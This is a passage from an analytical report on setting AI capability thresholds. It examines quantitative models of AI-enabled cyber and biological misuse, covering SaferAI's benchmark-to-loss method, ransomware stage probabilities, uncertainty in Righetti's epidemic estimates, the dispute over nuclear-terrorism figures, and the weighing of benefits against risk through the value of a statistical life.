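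Sceptics question whether AI helps attackers significantly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) cites the RAND trial, in which 45 participants planned attacks in groups with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. The groups with a model did not score significantly higher. The trial used much weaker models than those now available, so it provides little evidence about current uplift. But a sceptic could accept Righetti's arithmetic and still expect few extra deaths, because his figures for the AI scenario apply only if a model produces the trial results he assumes.

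## Published models of cyber misuse

Criminals attack computer systems every day, so modellers of cyber misuse have far more past cases to work from than Righetti had for epidemics. The most detailed models come from two companion papers by Murray and colleagues, published by the research organisation SaferAI in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes how to convert an AI model's benchmark scores into an estimate of yearly harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

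### From benchmark scores to yearly losses

The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. The categories allow 560 combinations, so the modellers keep those that are realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI.
2. Break each scenario into the four factors of the basic equation, and split the chance of success into the stages of the attack.
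3. Estimate each factor's baseline value, with little or no use of AI.
4. Choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities, such as benchmark scores, that help estimate the factors.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take if an AI model reached a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation.

The stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access. The modellers include a stage only if failing at it would end the attack. An attacker can get through some stages in more than one way. If phishing works 40 percent of the time and exploiting a software flaw works 30 percent of the time, an attacker who can try both independently has a 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 58 percent chance that at least one works. If the attacker has to pick one, the chance of success is 40 or 30 percent.

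To link a benchmark to a factor, the modellers rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask experts to imagine an AI model that reliably solves every task up to that difficulty and none that are harder. The experts then estimate, for example, how often a criminal group with full access to that model would gain initial access. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value is in that range. They then discuss their answers as a group and estimate again.

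Experts' answers form a curve for each factor. If they put the chance of initial access at 70 percent for a model that solves tasks up to number 16, and at 90 percent for one that solves tasks up to number 31, a straight line between the two points gives 78 percent for a model that reaches task 22. Righetti's epidemic model instead compares a few fixed levels of AI help.

Each round of the simulation draws every factor from a single expert's ranges. An expert who expects AI to help with one stage may well expect it to help with others, and mixing experts' answers in the same round would hide that pattern.

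### Nine attacks and two benchmarks

The attackers in the scenarios range from amateurs with $1,000 to the best cyber unit of a leading state. The last column compares the baseline with the estimated yearly losses if attackers had the best AI of autumn 2025.

| Attackers | Scenario | Losses with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing, then altering an invoice | Largest rise |
| One to three people | Stealing data with bought passwords | Rise |
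| One to three people | Phishing for logins to sell | Rise |
| About ten professionals | Flooding a company's servers with traffic | Rise |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a small firm | Rise |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware against a large firm | Fall |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a smaller power utility | Rise |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage of a large power utility | Rise |
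| Top state unit | Espionage against a weapons maker | Fall |

Murray and colleagues considered more than 20 benchmarks and used two. Cybench consists of puzzles from security contests, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. It has no built-in ranking, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks and asked a specialist to check a sample. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so phishing, the scenario with the largest rise, has some of the least relevant indicators.

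Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. Each had to make 50 estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five specialists, such as a malware analyst, and had one human expert check for implausible answers.

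The language model's probabilities for the ransomware scenario were within 6 percent of the experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower, and the experts' estimate of the total rise in risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. If the experts are right, the other eight scenarios probably understate the rise. But one expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and nobody can yet check either set of estimates against actual losses.

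### Results for success, volume and targets

With the best AI of 2025, the chance that an attack succeeds rose in seven of the nine scenarios, all except espionage and data theft with bought passwords. The number of attacks rose most for phishing and data theft, and fell for espionage. The number of attempts per attacker was not the largest cause of change in any scenario, partly because the simulated experts thought more attempts would attract the police.

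The evidence that AI helps attackers move to bigger targets is mixed. As AI improved, more groups attacked small firms with ransomware, but the number attacking large firms barely rose. For power utilities, the number of attackers grew faster for large targets than for small ones, although successful attacks grew more slowly.

The falls in total losses for espionage and for ransomware against large firms are hard to take at face value. The simulated experts thought 2025 AI might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, which is possible. But the language model also tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline, and narrower ranges can lower the average by themselves. For quantities, the method calculates:

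*average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6*

Suppose the baseline damage per attack has a best guess of $1 million and a range from $0.1 million to $20 million, which gives an average of $4 million. If the estimate with AI has a best guess of $1.2 million and a range from $0.5 million to $2 million, the average is $1.2 million. The average falls by 70 percent even though the best guess rises by a fifth. A threshold derived from such a model could permit more capability because an overconfident estimator gave too narrow a range.

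### Ransomware against a small firm

In the ransomware scenario, about 200 criminal groups attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. A group breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the firm's data, locks its files and demands payment, typically aiming for about $100,000. For each stage where the researchers estimated the effect of AI, the table shows the baseline chance and the largest factor by which perfect help with that stage alone could multiply the total.

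| Stage | Baseline chance | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining initial access | 60% | 1.7 times |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 2 times |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 1.4 times |
| Moving to other machines | 65% | 1.5 times |
| Locking the files | 80% | 1.25 times |
| Getting the victim to pay | about 30% | 3.3 times |

The success probabilities of the first five stages multiply to 10.9 percent, and including payment lowers the total to 3.3 percent. The true baseline is probably somewhat lower, because the researchers did not ask about stages that already succeed at least 85 percent of the time. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this scenario's probabilities in its own model and gets about 8.4 percent for a chain that includes data theft. Adding one or two easy stages to the 10.9 percent chain would give a similar figure.

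Perfect technical help would raise the 10.9 percent to 100 percent, a ninefold gain, but the victim would still pay only about 30 percent of the time. Payment was one of the stages on which the human experts disagreed most. Some thought a capable model would find more damaging data and write better threats. Others replied that payment depends on company policy and that the police have professional negotiators. They also noted that coding and persuasion skills are less closely linked in newer models, because developers now train these models heavily on technical tasks.

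The experts also disagreed about how many new groups would appear. Some argued that the hardest barrier to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical. The LockBit gang, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to reuse old ransomware code and work alone, at least in countries with weak policing.

Suppose AI raises the chance of initial access to 90 percent and of running code to 75 percent, while the number of groups grows from 200 to 250 and each makes twice as many attempts. The chance that an attempt becomes a paid attack is then 2.25 times as high, at 7.4 percent, and the number of paid attacks is 1.25 × 2 × 2.25 = 5.6 times as high. Murray and colleagues split such a rise among its factors by taking the logarithm of each factor's gain, which turns the multiplication into a sum. Here 47 percent of the rise would come from better success,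 40 percent from more attempts and 13 percent from more groups, so a test that measured only success would miss over half of the rise.

### What frequent attacks make possible

Cyberattacks are frequent enough for modellers to measure a baseline. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues rely on a 2026 estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate combines surveys of British businesses and American individuals with global spending on security. Its interval spans a factor of 10, while Righetti's interval for the yearly chance of an epidemic spans a factor of 70.

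Specialists also know enough about cyberattacks to notice a wrong estimate. Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities in a baseline model, and the reasons given for them, then sent the model to a reviewer without telling him about the changes. He objected to all three. The test had only one reviewer, and he might have missed subtler errors, but a similar test would be harder to run for epidemics because experts disagree so widely about the true values.

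The predictions can also be proved wrong within a few years. If a model predicts that losses will rise tenfold and they barely move, something in the model is mistaken. One of SaferAI's models predicts that ransomware groups will carry out many more attacks that both steal and lock data once AI can solve all of BountyBench, and security companies could look for that rise. Working out the cause of any rise would be harder, because AI models, defences and criminal habits all change at once. The gang Cl0p, for example, used to both steal and lock its victims' files but now increasingly only steals them.

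Even good records of attacks leave gaps in the data on individual stages, because attackers publicise their successes and say little about their failures. Estimates of the chance of moving from one machine to another inside a small firm therefore rely partly on specialists' judgment, even though the total number of ransomware attacks is fairly well known.

### Benchmarks that AI models outgrow

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. Two models that solve every task then get the same risk estimate, even if one is far more dangerous. Murray and colleagues therefore require indicators on which the top models still score well below the maximum.

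Cybench met that condition when they ran their simulations in October 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55 percent of the 37 tasks on which Anthropic tested it. By July 2026 the top score was about 93 percent, and Anterola and colleagues excluded the benchmark as saturated. If that score covers all 42 tasks in the current set, it means 39 tasks were solved. The hardest task the experts considered is number 38, so the factors linked to Cybench would be at their maximum seven months after SaferAI published the models.

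BountyBench may have stayed unsaturated for longer, but the evidence is weak. Anterola and colleagues call it unsaturated because models solve at most five of its 47 tasks. That figure appears to be the 2025 result for OpenAI's o3 that SaferAI used, and SaferAI had already warned that the leaderboard lacked newer models.

That result also shows how much information the conversion from score to risk loses. Counting from the easiest, the five tasks o3 solved rank 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, and these ranks add up to 113. The researchers added up the ranks of all the tasks, starting from the easiest, and stopped before the total passed 113. This gave 14 tasks (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105), so they treated o3 as able to solve the 14 easiest, although it had failed 12 of them and solved three harder ones. For the human experts' version, they used a task that they say ranks 13th, but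 their table puts it 16th, beyond the cut-off. If the table is right, the rule should have selected a task ranked 3rd, and the rise that the experts attributed to 2025 AI is probably too large.

Replacing an outgrown benchmark means asking the experts again, which takes weeks or months for each scenario. CyberGym, a possible successor, tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in real software. The best result on its full set of 1,507 tasks was about 20 percent, but GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 percent on a subset that OpenAI ran with its own set-up. A capability threshold written as a CyberGym score would therefore have to specify the version and the set-up.

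### Beyond the scores that experts considered

Murray and colleagues suggest extending the curve from score to risk beyond the experts' answers. Estimating risk between two answers is reasonable, but the answers give little guide to risk past the last one. For initial access, the human experts saw little gain from AI that solves the easier tasks, then a sudden jump, then little further gain. For locking the files, they saw almost no gain until the hardest tasks, where their estimates rose sharply. A straight line fitted to either set of estimates would be wrong at the highest scores.

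The experts' estimates of quantities also spread further apart as the tasks got harder. Probabilities cannot exceed 100 percent, but quantities such as the number of attackers have no such limit, so extending the curve adds the most error to the factors on which experts already disagree most.

AI models have changed quickly since the experts answered. The UK AI Security Institute tests them on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed 11 steps on average and never finished in 15 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished two of ten attempts the following spring, and Claude Mythos Preview finished six of ten. Models also got up to 59 percent further when they could process ten times as much text. A score therefore depends partly on how much the tester spends, and an attacker with a larger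 budget may get more out of the same model than the test measured.

### Attacks with no past

The number of human attackers and the hours they worked limited past losses. An AI system that runs whole attacks by itself removes that limit. Anterola and colleagues treat the extra attacks as a fraction of past ones and acknowledge that this estimate may be far too low if attacks run at machine speed.

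The method fails for attacks that nobody makes today. If no amateurs attack uranium plants, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. Someone has to guess the number directly, as Righetti did for epidemics. Murray and colleagues accept that their choice of scenarios favours familiar attacks, and argue that new kinds will be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is fair for a one-year forecast made in 2025, but a threshold usually has to last longer.

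Another gap is rare disasters, because the experts gave ranges for average damage and people find it hard to include an extreme attack in an average. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately. As it stands, their method would suit a limit on expected losses from ordinary crime better than a limit on the yearly chance of an attack that costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

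### Other quantitative approaches

Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), whose work Murray and colleagues summarise, measure the cost of attacks rather than their probability of success. They studied more than 12,000 real cases of attempted AI use in cyberattacks, looked for stages that take at least a tenth of an attacker's resources, and measured how much AI reduces the cost of those stages. Cost is easier to observe than success, but estimating the additional deaths or financial losses also requires estimating how many more attacks would occur if they were cheaper.

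Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use, to AI in general. According to the same summary, they start from a model's abilities, knowledge and access, then trace how each could lead to harm. They multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone then misuses it, and the chance that the misuse causes harm. For example, chances of 50, 10 and 2 percent give a result of one in 1,000. They place each result in a broad likelihood band, and a ten-level risk matrix combines that band with the severity of the harm.

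The broad bands suit a subject with so little data. The search for hazards is more systematic than picking nine scenarios, though Murray and colleagues think it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The bands are less useful for finding a threshold, because a model could make an attack five times as likely and the probability could still fall within the same band, such as one in 1,000 to one in 100.

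The model by Anterola and colleagues is the most direct attempt to compare cyber risk with a limit. They estimate that offering an AI model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview to the public would add $67.9 billion a year to cyber losses, with about $49.7 billion coming from phishing, invoice fraud and common malware, and the rest from more skilled attackers. They don't deduct anything for the help that the same AI model gives defenders. The inputs are mostly their own judgments, chosen so that the baseline adds up to $500 billion, and they calculate single values without running a simulation.

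### Solving for access instead of capability

None of these studies calculates the capability at which losses would exceed a tolerable level. Murray and colleagues sketch a procedure in which a regulator scales a general limit down to one scenario, finds how strong a developer's safeguards must be to stay below it, and checks whether they are. The procedure solves for the strength of the safeguards rather than for capability, and they give no worked example.

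Anterola and colleagues do work backward, but they solve for access. They take $1 billion a year as the reference and ask how far a company would have to reduce exposure compared with public access:

*permitted exposure = $1 billion / $67.9 billion ≈ 1.5 percent*

The $1 billion figure comes from California's definition of a catastrophe, which applies to a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. They acknowledge the mismatch and use it only as a rough guide. The 1.5 percent also depends on the $500 billion baseline, and using the low end of that estimate would raise the permitted exposure to about 7 percent.

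Their proposed capability threshold would require a developer to add safeguards once its model's success rate at completing the whole simulated company attack is above zero. They chose this point because no model had completed the attack before 2026, rather than deriving it from the dollar figures, and say the rule would stand even if those figures changed. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the interval they specify, a single success is enough, since one success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25 percent.

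SaferAI's curves would allow a true derivation, which the invented figures for initial access from earlier in this section can illustrate. If ransomware against small firms cost $40 million a year and society would tolerate another $10 million, losses could rise by a quarter. If nothing else changed, the chance of initial access could then rise from 60 to 75 percent. On the curve, 75 percent corresponds to a model that reliably solves tasks up to about number 20, which would be the capability threshold. If the same model also led criminals to make 10 percent more attempts, the chance could rise only to 68 percent, and the threshold would fall below task 16.

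This threshold would cover one kind of attack. SaferAI's nine scenarios are too narrow to cover all cybercrime, even together, so a regulator with a single limit for the whole category would first have to divide that limit among scenarios.

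## How far the limit moves when the inputs are uncertain

A capability limit calculated from a risk model is only as accurate as the model's inputs. For misuse, the calculation ends in a division, with the tolerable level T on top and every factor that a capability test cannot measure underneath:

*permitted increase in success = T / (people × attempt rate × other chances × deaths per attack)*

The estimates are multiplied together, so an error in any of them changes the permitted increase by the same factor. If the true attempt rate is ten times the estimate, the permitted increase should have been a tenth as large. Two tenfold errors in the same direction change the permitted increase a hundredfold, while errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

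Righetti's baseline figures imply about 780 extra deaths a year for each additional percentage point of science graduates who could do the laboratory work. The table repeats that calculation with death tolls ten times lower and ten times higher.

| Average deaths per epidemic | Extra deaths a year per percentage point | Permitted increase if T is 25 | Permitted increase if T is 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
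| 250,000 | 78 | 0.32 points | 32 points |
| 2.5 million | 780 | 0.032 points | 3.2 points |
| 25 million | 7,800 | 0.0032 points | 0.32 points |

Righetti's proposed threshold is an increase of ten points. If T is 2,500, a model at that threshold is acceptable in the top row, three times over the limit in the middle row and 31 times over in the bottom row. If T is 25, the model exceeds the limit in every row, so the error does not affect the decision.

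A limit stated as a ratio is also sensitive to the baseline success rate. An increase of 0.032 percentage points multiplies a baseline of 1 percent by 1.03 and a baseline of 0.1 percent by 1.32. Righetti's range for graduates is 0.1 to 4 percent.

### How wide the estimates are

Righetti's 11 reviewers gave a low and a high value for each quantity, chosen so that the true value would fall between them nine times in ten. The table gives the median low and high values from the six specialists.

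| Quantity | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People capable of an attack | 20,000 to 238,000 (12-fold) | 50,000 to 850,000 (17-fold) |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.01% to 1% (100-fold) | 0.08% to 4.3% (54-fold) |
| Expected deaths a year | 58 to 237,000 (4,100-fold) | 500 to 550,000 (1,100-fold) |

Righetti summarises the uncertainty as one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) for the number of capable people, two for the probability of an epidemic and three for deaths. Each step from the laboratory towards the final harm widens the range because it adds assumptions about the world.

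The medians understate how much the reviewers disagreed. For several inputs, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. If three people give ranges of 1 to 10, 100 to 1,000, and 10,000 to 100,000, the median range is 100 to 1,000. That range spans a factor of ten, although the group's answers span a factor of 100,000.

### How separate errors combine

Multiplying all the low values, and then all the high ones, exaggerates the uncertainty, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. If the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, an analyst can instead combine the ranges by taking the logarithm of each range's high value divided by its low value, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root. Two tenfold ranges each have a base-10 logarithm of 1, so the combined range has a logarithm of √2, or about 1.41. That is a factor of about 26, compared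 with 100 from multiplying the extremes.

Applying this to Righetti's 90 percent ranges for science graduates shows how much each input contributes.

| Input | 90% range | High divided by low | Share of combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford the equipment | 10 to 40 million | 4 | 3% |
| Laboratory success | 0.1% to 4% | 40 | 21% |
| Operational success | 10% to 70% | 7 | 6% |
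| Attempts per million people a year | 0.003 to 0.3 | 100 | 33% |
| Chance that an attack causes an epidemic | 10% to 40% | 4 | 3% |
| Deaths per epidemic | 100,000 to 10 million | 100 | 33% |

Multiplying the extremes gives a range of about 45 million to one, while treating the errors as independent gives about 2,900 to one. Righetti's simulation of all three groups gives a range of only 240 to one for deaths, partly because errors for one group can offset errors for another. That helps only if the errors are independent, but somebody who underestimates how many graduates would attempt an attack probably underestimates it for people with doctorates too.

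A simulation also leaves out whatever the modeller did not think of. Bunn (2006) notes in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* that the choice of model structure typically adds far more uncertainty than the values of the inputs, but he does not try to estimate this structural uncertainty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that high confidence in an overall claim requires very high confidence in each part. An analyst who is 95 percent sure of each of ten independent parts can be only about 60 percent sure of the whole. Murray and colleagues still believe that giving every input a range and simulating the results allows confident overall claims. It does if the claim is broad enough to cover the whole range of results, such as "between 50 and 200,000 deaths", but a claim that broad rarely settles where a limit should be.

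### Which inputs research could narrow

Trials can measure laboratory success better than any other input, but the division that produces the limit does not use it. Even a perfect trial of how much a model raises success would therefore leave the limit as uncertain as before. Combining the ranges of the other five inputs makes the highest limit about 1,200 times the lowest. With T at 25, the permitted increase runs from about 2 graduates in 100,000 to 3 in 100.

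Part of that width comes from combining uncertainty about the average death toll with variation between epidemics. The death toll of the next epidemic would be unpredictable even if analysts knew the average exactly, but a limit on expected deaths depends only on the average. The averages Righetti compares, with and without the very largest epidemics, mostly lie between 0.4 million and 4.5 million deaths, a range of about tenfold. Using that range instead of the hundredfold one narrows the uncertainty in the limit from about 1,200-fold to 350-fold.

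The attempt rate then accounts for most of the remaining uncertainty. Narrowing it from a hundredfold to a tenfold range would reduce the uncertainty in the limit to about 70-fold. Knowing the exact values of the number of people, operational success and the chance of an epidemic would, for all three together, reduce it only to about 170-fold. Righetti expects the attempt rate to be harder to pin down than the other inputs. He thinks laboratory trials and tests of how well suppliers screen orders for genetic material are more promising in the near term. The trials would improve the estimate of a model's effect, and the screening tests would improve one of the smaller terms in the limit.

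### Mean, median or 95th percentile

"Expected deaths" becomes ambiguous when the estimate is uncertain. An analyst could compare T with the median, the mean, or a high value such as the 95th percentile, which the true figure has a 5 percent chance of exceeding. For a lognormal estimate, the ratios between these three values depend only on the ratio of the top of the 90 percent range to the bottom.

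| 90% range spans a factor of | Mean divided by median | 95th percentile divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 100 |

If the range spans a factor of 1,000 and the median estimate is 25 deaths a year, the mean is about 230 and the 95th percentile about 790. A regulator with a limit of 25 deaths a year would accept the model based on the median but reject it based on the mean or the 95th percentile. For the mean to meet the limit, the model would have to add about a ninth as much risk.

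In the worked example with the five full ranges, the limit is 8 graduates in 10,000 if T applies to the median, 8 in 100,000 if it applies to the mean and 2 in 100,000 if it applies to the 95th percentile. The 3 in 10,000 in the middle row of the first table matches none of these because it combines an average death toll with median values for the other inputs.

The mean suits a limit on expected deaths. If a model has an even chance of causing either 1 death a year or 99, the expected toll is 50 deaths a year, and the median would not reflect how bad the worse case is. But the mean depends heavily on cases nobody has observed. When the range spans a factor of 1,000, about two-thirds of the mean comes from the worst 5 percent of possibilities. Changing the assumed shape of the distribution in that region can move the limit several-fold without any new evidence.

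Applying T to the mean also makes the limit stricter when the inputs are more uncertain. If research narrows the range from a factor of 1,000 to 100 and the median stays the same, the mean falls by 70 percent and the permitted increase more than triples. A developer that does the research gets a higher limit, but an overconfident developer gets the same benefit, so a regulator would need to check how developers arrived at their ranges.

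### When attempts and success rise together

Righetti's simulations show that varying one input at a time can greatly underestimate their combined effect. Raising only graduates' attempt rate, to one per million people, leaves deaths below 33,000 a year, and raising only their laboratory success leaves deaths below 10,000. Raising both gives more than 100,000 deaths a year, over twice the sum of those two figures, because there are more attackers and each is more likely to succeed.

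A limit therefore depends on how strongly attempts respond to success. Suppose attempts rise by *e* percent for each 1 percent rise in the chance of success. Then:

*permitted multiple of success = (permitted multiple of harm)^(1/(1+e))*

If a limit allows harm to quadruple and attempts do not rise with the chance of success, that chance may also quadruple, from 1 to 4 percent. If attempts rise half as fast as the chance of success, it may reach only 2.5 percent, and if they rise equally fast, only 2 percent. The difference is smaller in absolute terms when the limit is stricter. If harm may rise by only 3 percent, the chance of success may rise by 3 percent when attempts do not respond and by 1.5 percent when they respond fully. A regulator who assumes that *e* lies between 0 and 1 therefore knows that, under a strict limit, ignoring the response makes the permitted rise in success at most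 about twice too large. If harm may rise a hundredfold, ignoring it makes the permitted chance of success up to ten times too high.

### The dispute over nuclear terrorism

Analysts of nuclear terrorism have long argued over whether estimates this uncertain are useful. Bunn assumed that two groups were capable of an attack, that each had a 30 percent chance per year of trying to acquire a weapon or its materials, and that 5.6 percent of attempts would end in an explosion. This gives a 3.4 percent chance of an attack per year and 29 percent over ten years. Halving both the chance of acquiring the materials and the chance of building a working weapon lowers the ten-year figure to 8 percent. The known cases implied an attempt rate of only 10 to 20 percent per group per year, but Bunn used 30 percent in case some attempts had gone undetected.

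John Mueller, a political scientist who considers the danger exaggerated, counts twenty obstacles between a terrorist group and a nuclear explosion. If the group has a 50 percent chance of clearing each one, it succeeds about once in a million tries. The security analyst Michael Levi considers a path with ten obstacles and an 80 percent chance of clearing each, which gives 11 percent. Both multiply the probabilities of clearing each obstacle, so the gap of more than 100,000-fold comes entirely from the number of obstacles they count and the odds they assign to each.

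Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, found published estimates of the yearly probability of nuclear terrorism ranging from one in three billion (Mueller) to more than one in two (Graham Allison). The gap is nine orders of magnitude, or closer to eight if Allison meant the probability over a decade, as Bunn's citation of him suggests. Downes and Hobbs conclude that nobody can meaningfully attach a number to this risk and that the published numbers are misleading. Where records are too sparse to give a frequency, a probability expresses one person's degree of belief. It has to be consistent with that person's other beliefs, but two careful analysts can still disagree and have no data to settle the matter.

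More elaborate modelling does not solve the problem of uncertain inputs. In the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), a committee criticised the US government's 2006 assessment for mathematical mistakes, for far more detail than the data could support and for how it modelled terrorists' behaviour. It concluded that officials should discard the 2006 assessment. The Department of Homeland Security contested the findings, compiled a response to the "alleged" mathematical errors and objected that some of the recommendations fell outside the committee's task of reviewing methods.

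If defensible inputs to a derived capability limit could give a permitted increase of anywhere from 2 graduates in 100,000 to 3 in 100, a developer can argue for a loose limit and a critic for a strict one, and both will have followed the method correctly. A limit that can vary a thousandfold restrains nobody, and its apparent precision may hide that the choice of inputs decided the result.

### What a wide estimate can still settle

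Downes and Hobbs would still use models to find where experts disagree, and then direct research there. Bunn likewise uses his model to make assumptions explicit, and invites readers to substitute their own numbers. Publishing the steps also lets readers find mistakes. Bunn calculated that a modest counterterrorism effort would cut the ten-year probability from 29 to 9.4 percent, but he applied the reduction to the yearly chance of an attack instead of the chance that an attempt succeeds. The correct result is about 15 percent, so the effort would cut the risk by about half instead of two-thirds.

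When estimates are explicit, the historical record can also rule out extreme ones. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog by nonproliferation specialists, objected to a figure of 20 percent a year because it implies a chance of nearly 90 percent over a decade. No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon in the two decades since Bunn's article. The chance of that record would be about 1 percent at 20 percent a year and about 50 percent at Bunn's 3.4 percent, and at Mueller's estimate it would be almost certain. The record therefore all but eliminates the 20 percent figure, but it favours Mueller's estimate over Bunn's by only two to one, even though the two differ by a factor of 100 million.

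Comparisons can be more reliable than the estimates they use, because shared errors cancel. If one AI model raises graduates' laboratory success rate by ten percentage points and another raises it by five, the first adds twice as much risk, whatever the attempt rate or death toll. The errors do not cancel when the two models help different people. A model that mainly helps experts could be more or less dangerous than one that mainly helps novices, depending on the inputs that analysts know least about.

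A wide range can still settle a decision if T, the limit on extra deaths, lies outside it. Righetti's range for total deaths in his main AI scenario is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, and most of those deaths come from AI. A limit of 25 extra deaths would rule out the model even at the bottom of the range, and a limit of a million would allow it even at the top. With a limit of 10,000, the answer depends on the inputs. The uncertainty therefore matters much more when choosing the exact capability at which safeguards begin than when judging a model far over the limit.

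### Whether rapid progress makes the error small

Another argument for using such limits relies on the speed of AI progress. If the harm a new model could add doubles at a steady pace, setting a limit too high by a factor of k only delays its effect by log₂(k) doublings.

| Limit too high by a factor of | Doublings | Delay if harm doubles every 4 months | Delay if harm doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
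| 2 | 1 | 4 months | 1 year |
| 10 | 3.3 | 13 months | 3.3 years |
| 32 | 5 | 20 months | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.3 years | 10 years |

An analyst who picks the middle of a thousandfold range would usually be wrong by no more than a factor of 32 in either direction. That is an error of at most five years at the slower pace and at most 20 months at the faster pace, which is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law.

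The argument assumes that the harm itself doubles, not just a measure of ability such as a benchmark score. Nobody has shown this for biological misuse. The 2025 laboratory trial found no clear advantage for novices with AI, and one trial cannot measure a growth rate. The evidence is better for cyberattacks. On the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, the best success rate rose from zero to six in ten within about half a year, so any limit between roughly 10 and 50 percent would have taken effect at nearly the same time.

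Growth also has to continue across the whole range of error. If 1 percent of graduates can do the laboratory work, that share can double at most six times, because a seventh doubling would take it past 100 percent, and other obstacles may stop it sooner. A limit set too high might then never take effect.

Even if growth is steady, a short delay can do serious harm. Suppose T is 25 deaths a year and the limit is 1,000 times too high. A model at that limit would add 25,000 deaths a year, whether reaching it took three years or ten. If the developer had published the weights by then, it could not undo the release. The argument from speed is therefore more useful for deciding when to start building safeguards, since starting 20 months early is a modest mistake, than for deciding how capable a model may be before it needs them.

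## Counting defensive and economic benefits against the risk

The derivations so far count only harm. A model that could help a terrorist may also help a doctor diagnose patients or a software company find its own security flaws, and a developer will argue that these gains should count too. Subtracting benefits from harm is called netting. It turns the tolerable level, T, into a tolerable balance:

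*permitted harm = T + benefits, measured in the same unit*

Suppose T is 25 extra deaths a year and a model would prevent 500 deaths a year through better medical advice. If the deaths prevented were subtracted from the deaths caused, the model could cause 525 a year and stay within T. With Righetti's baseline figures, the permitted increase in science graduates' laboratory success would rise from 0.03 to 0.67 percentage points. The limit would depend almost entirely on the estimate of the medical benefit.

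Koessler and colleagues agree that greater benefits justify less strict limits, but they separate defining a limit from using it. They say regulators should always consider benefits when defining a limit. The common advice to ignore benefits above an unacceptable level of risk seems to apply later, when someone compares an activity with the limit. A regulator that expected large medical gains from AI might therefore set T for every developer at 200 deaths a year instead of 25, but no developer could raise its own limit by claiming that its model was especially useful.

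### Putting a price on expected deaths

Many of AI's benefits are economic, so weighing them against the risk requires a way to compare deaths with dollars. Economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL), which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. In an example from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is $10 million. This figure does not put a price on any particular person's life.

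Righetti uses a VSL of about $8.75 million to convert the 12,000 extra deaths a year in his main AI scenario into roughly $100 billion a year. His worse scenario, with about 50,000 extra deaths, comes to about $440 billion. The table repeats both calculations with the US Department of Transportation's 2025 figure and with the average of the best estimates available to Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues (2010) in *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks*.

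| Value of a statistical life | 12,000 extra deaths a year | 50,000 extra deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| $6.5 million (Robinson and colleagues) | $78 billion | $325 billion |
| $8.75 million (Righetti) | $105 billion | $438 billion |
| $14.2 million (US Department of Transportation) | $170 billion | $710 billion |

Righetti treats $100 billion as the threshold for severe harm under OpenAI's policy, so his main scenario falls below it with the lowest value and above it with the other two. Part of the spread comes from rising prices and incomes, which raised the Department of Transportation's figure from $9.1 million in 2012 to $14.2 million in 2025. Robinson and colleagues add that people may perceive terrorism differently from the risks that US agencies usually value. Still, the highest value is only about twice the lowest, a small uncertainty compared with the thousandfold range in the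 number of deaths.

The conversion becomes doubtful when the risk to each person is large. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, notes that at a VSL of $10 million, preventing 100,000 deaths is worth $1 trillion. He gives reasons to think this is too high, including that the VSL measures what people pay for very small changes in risk. Someone who would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk probably cannot pay $1 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk.

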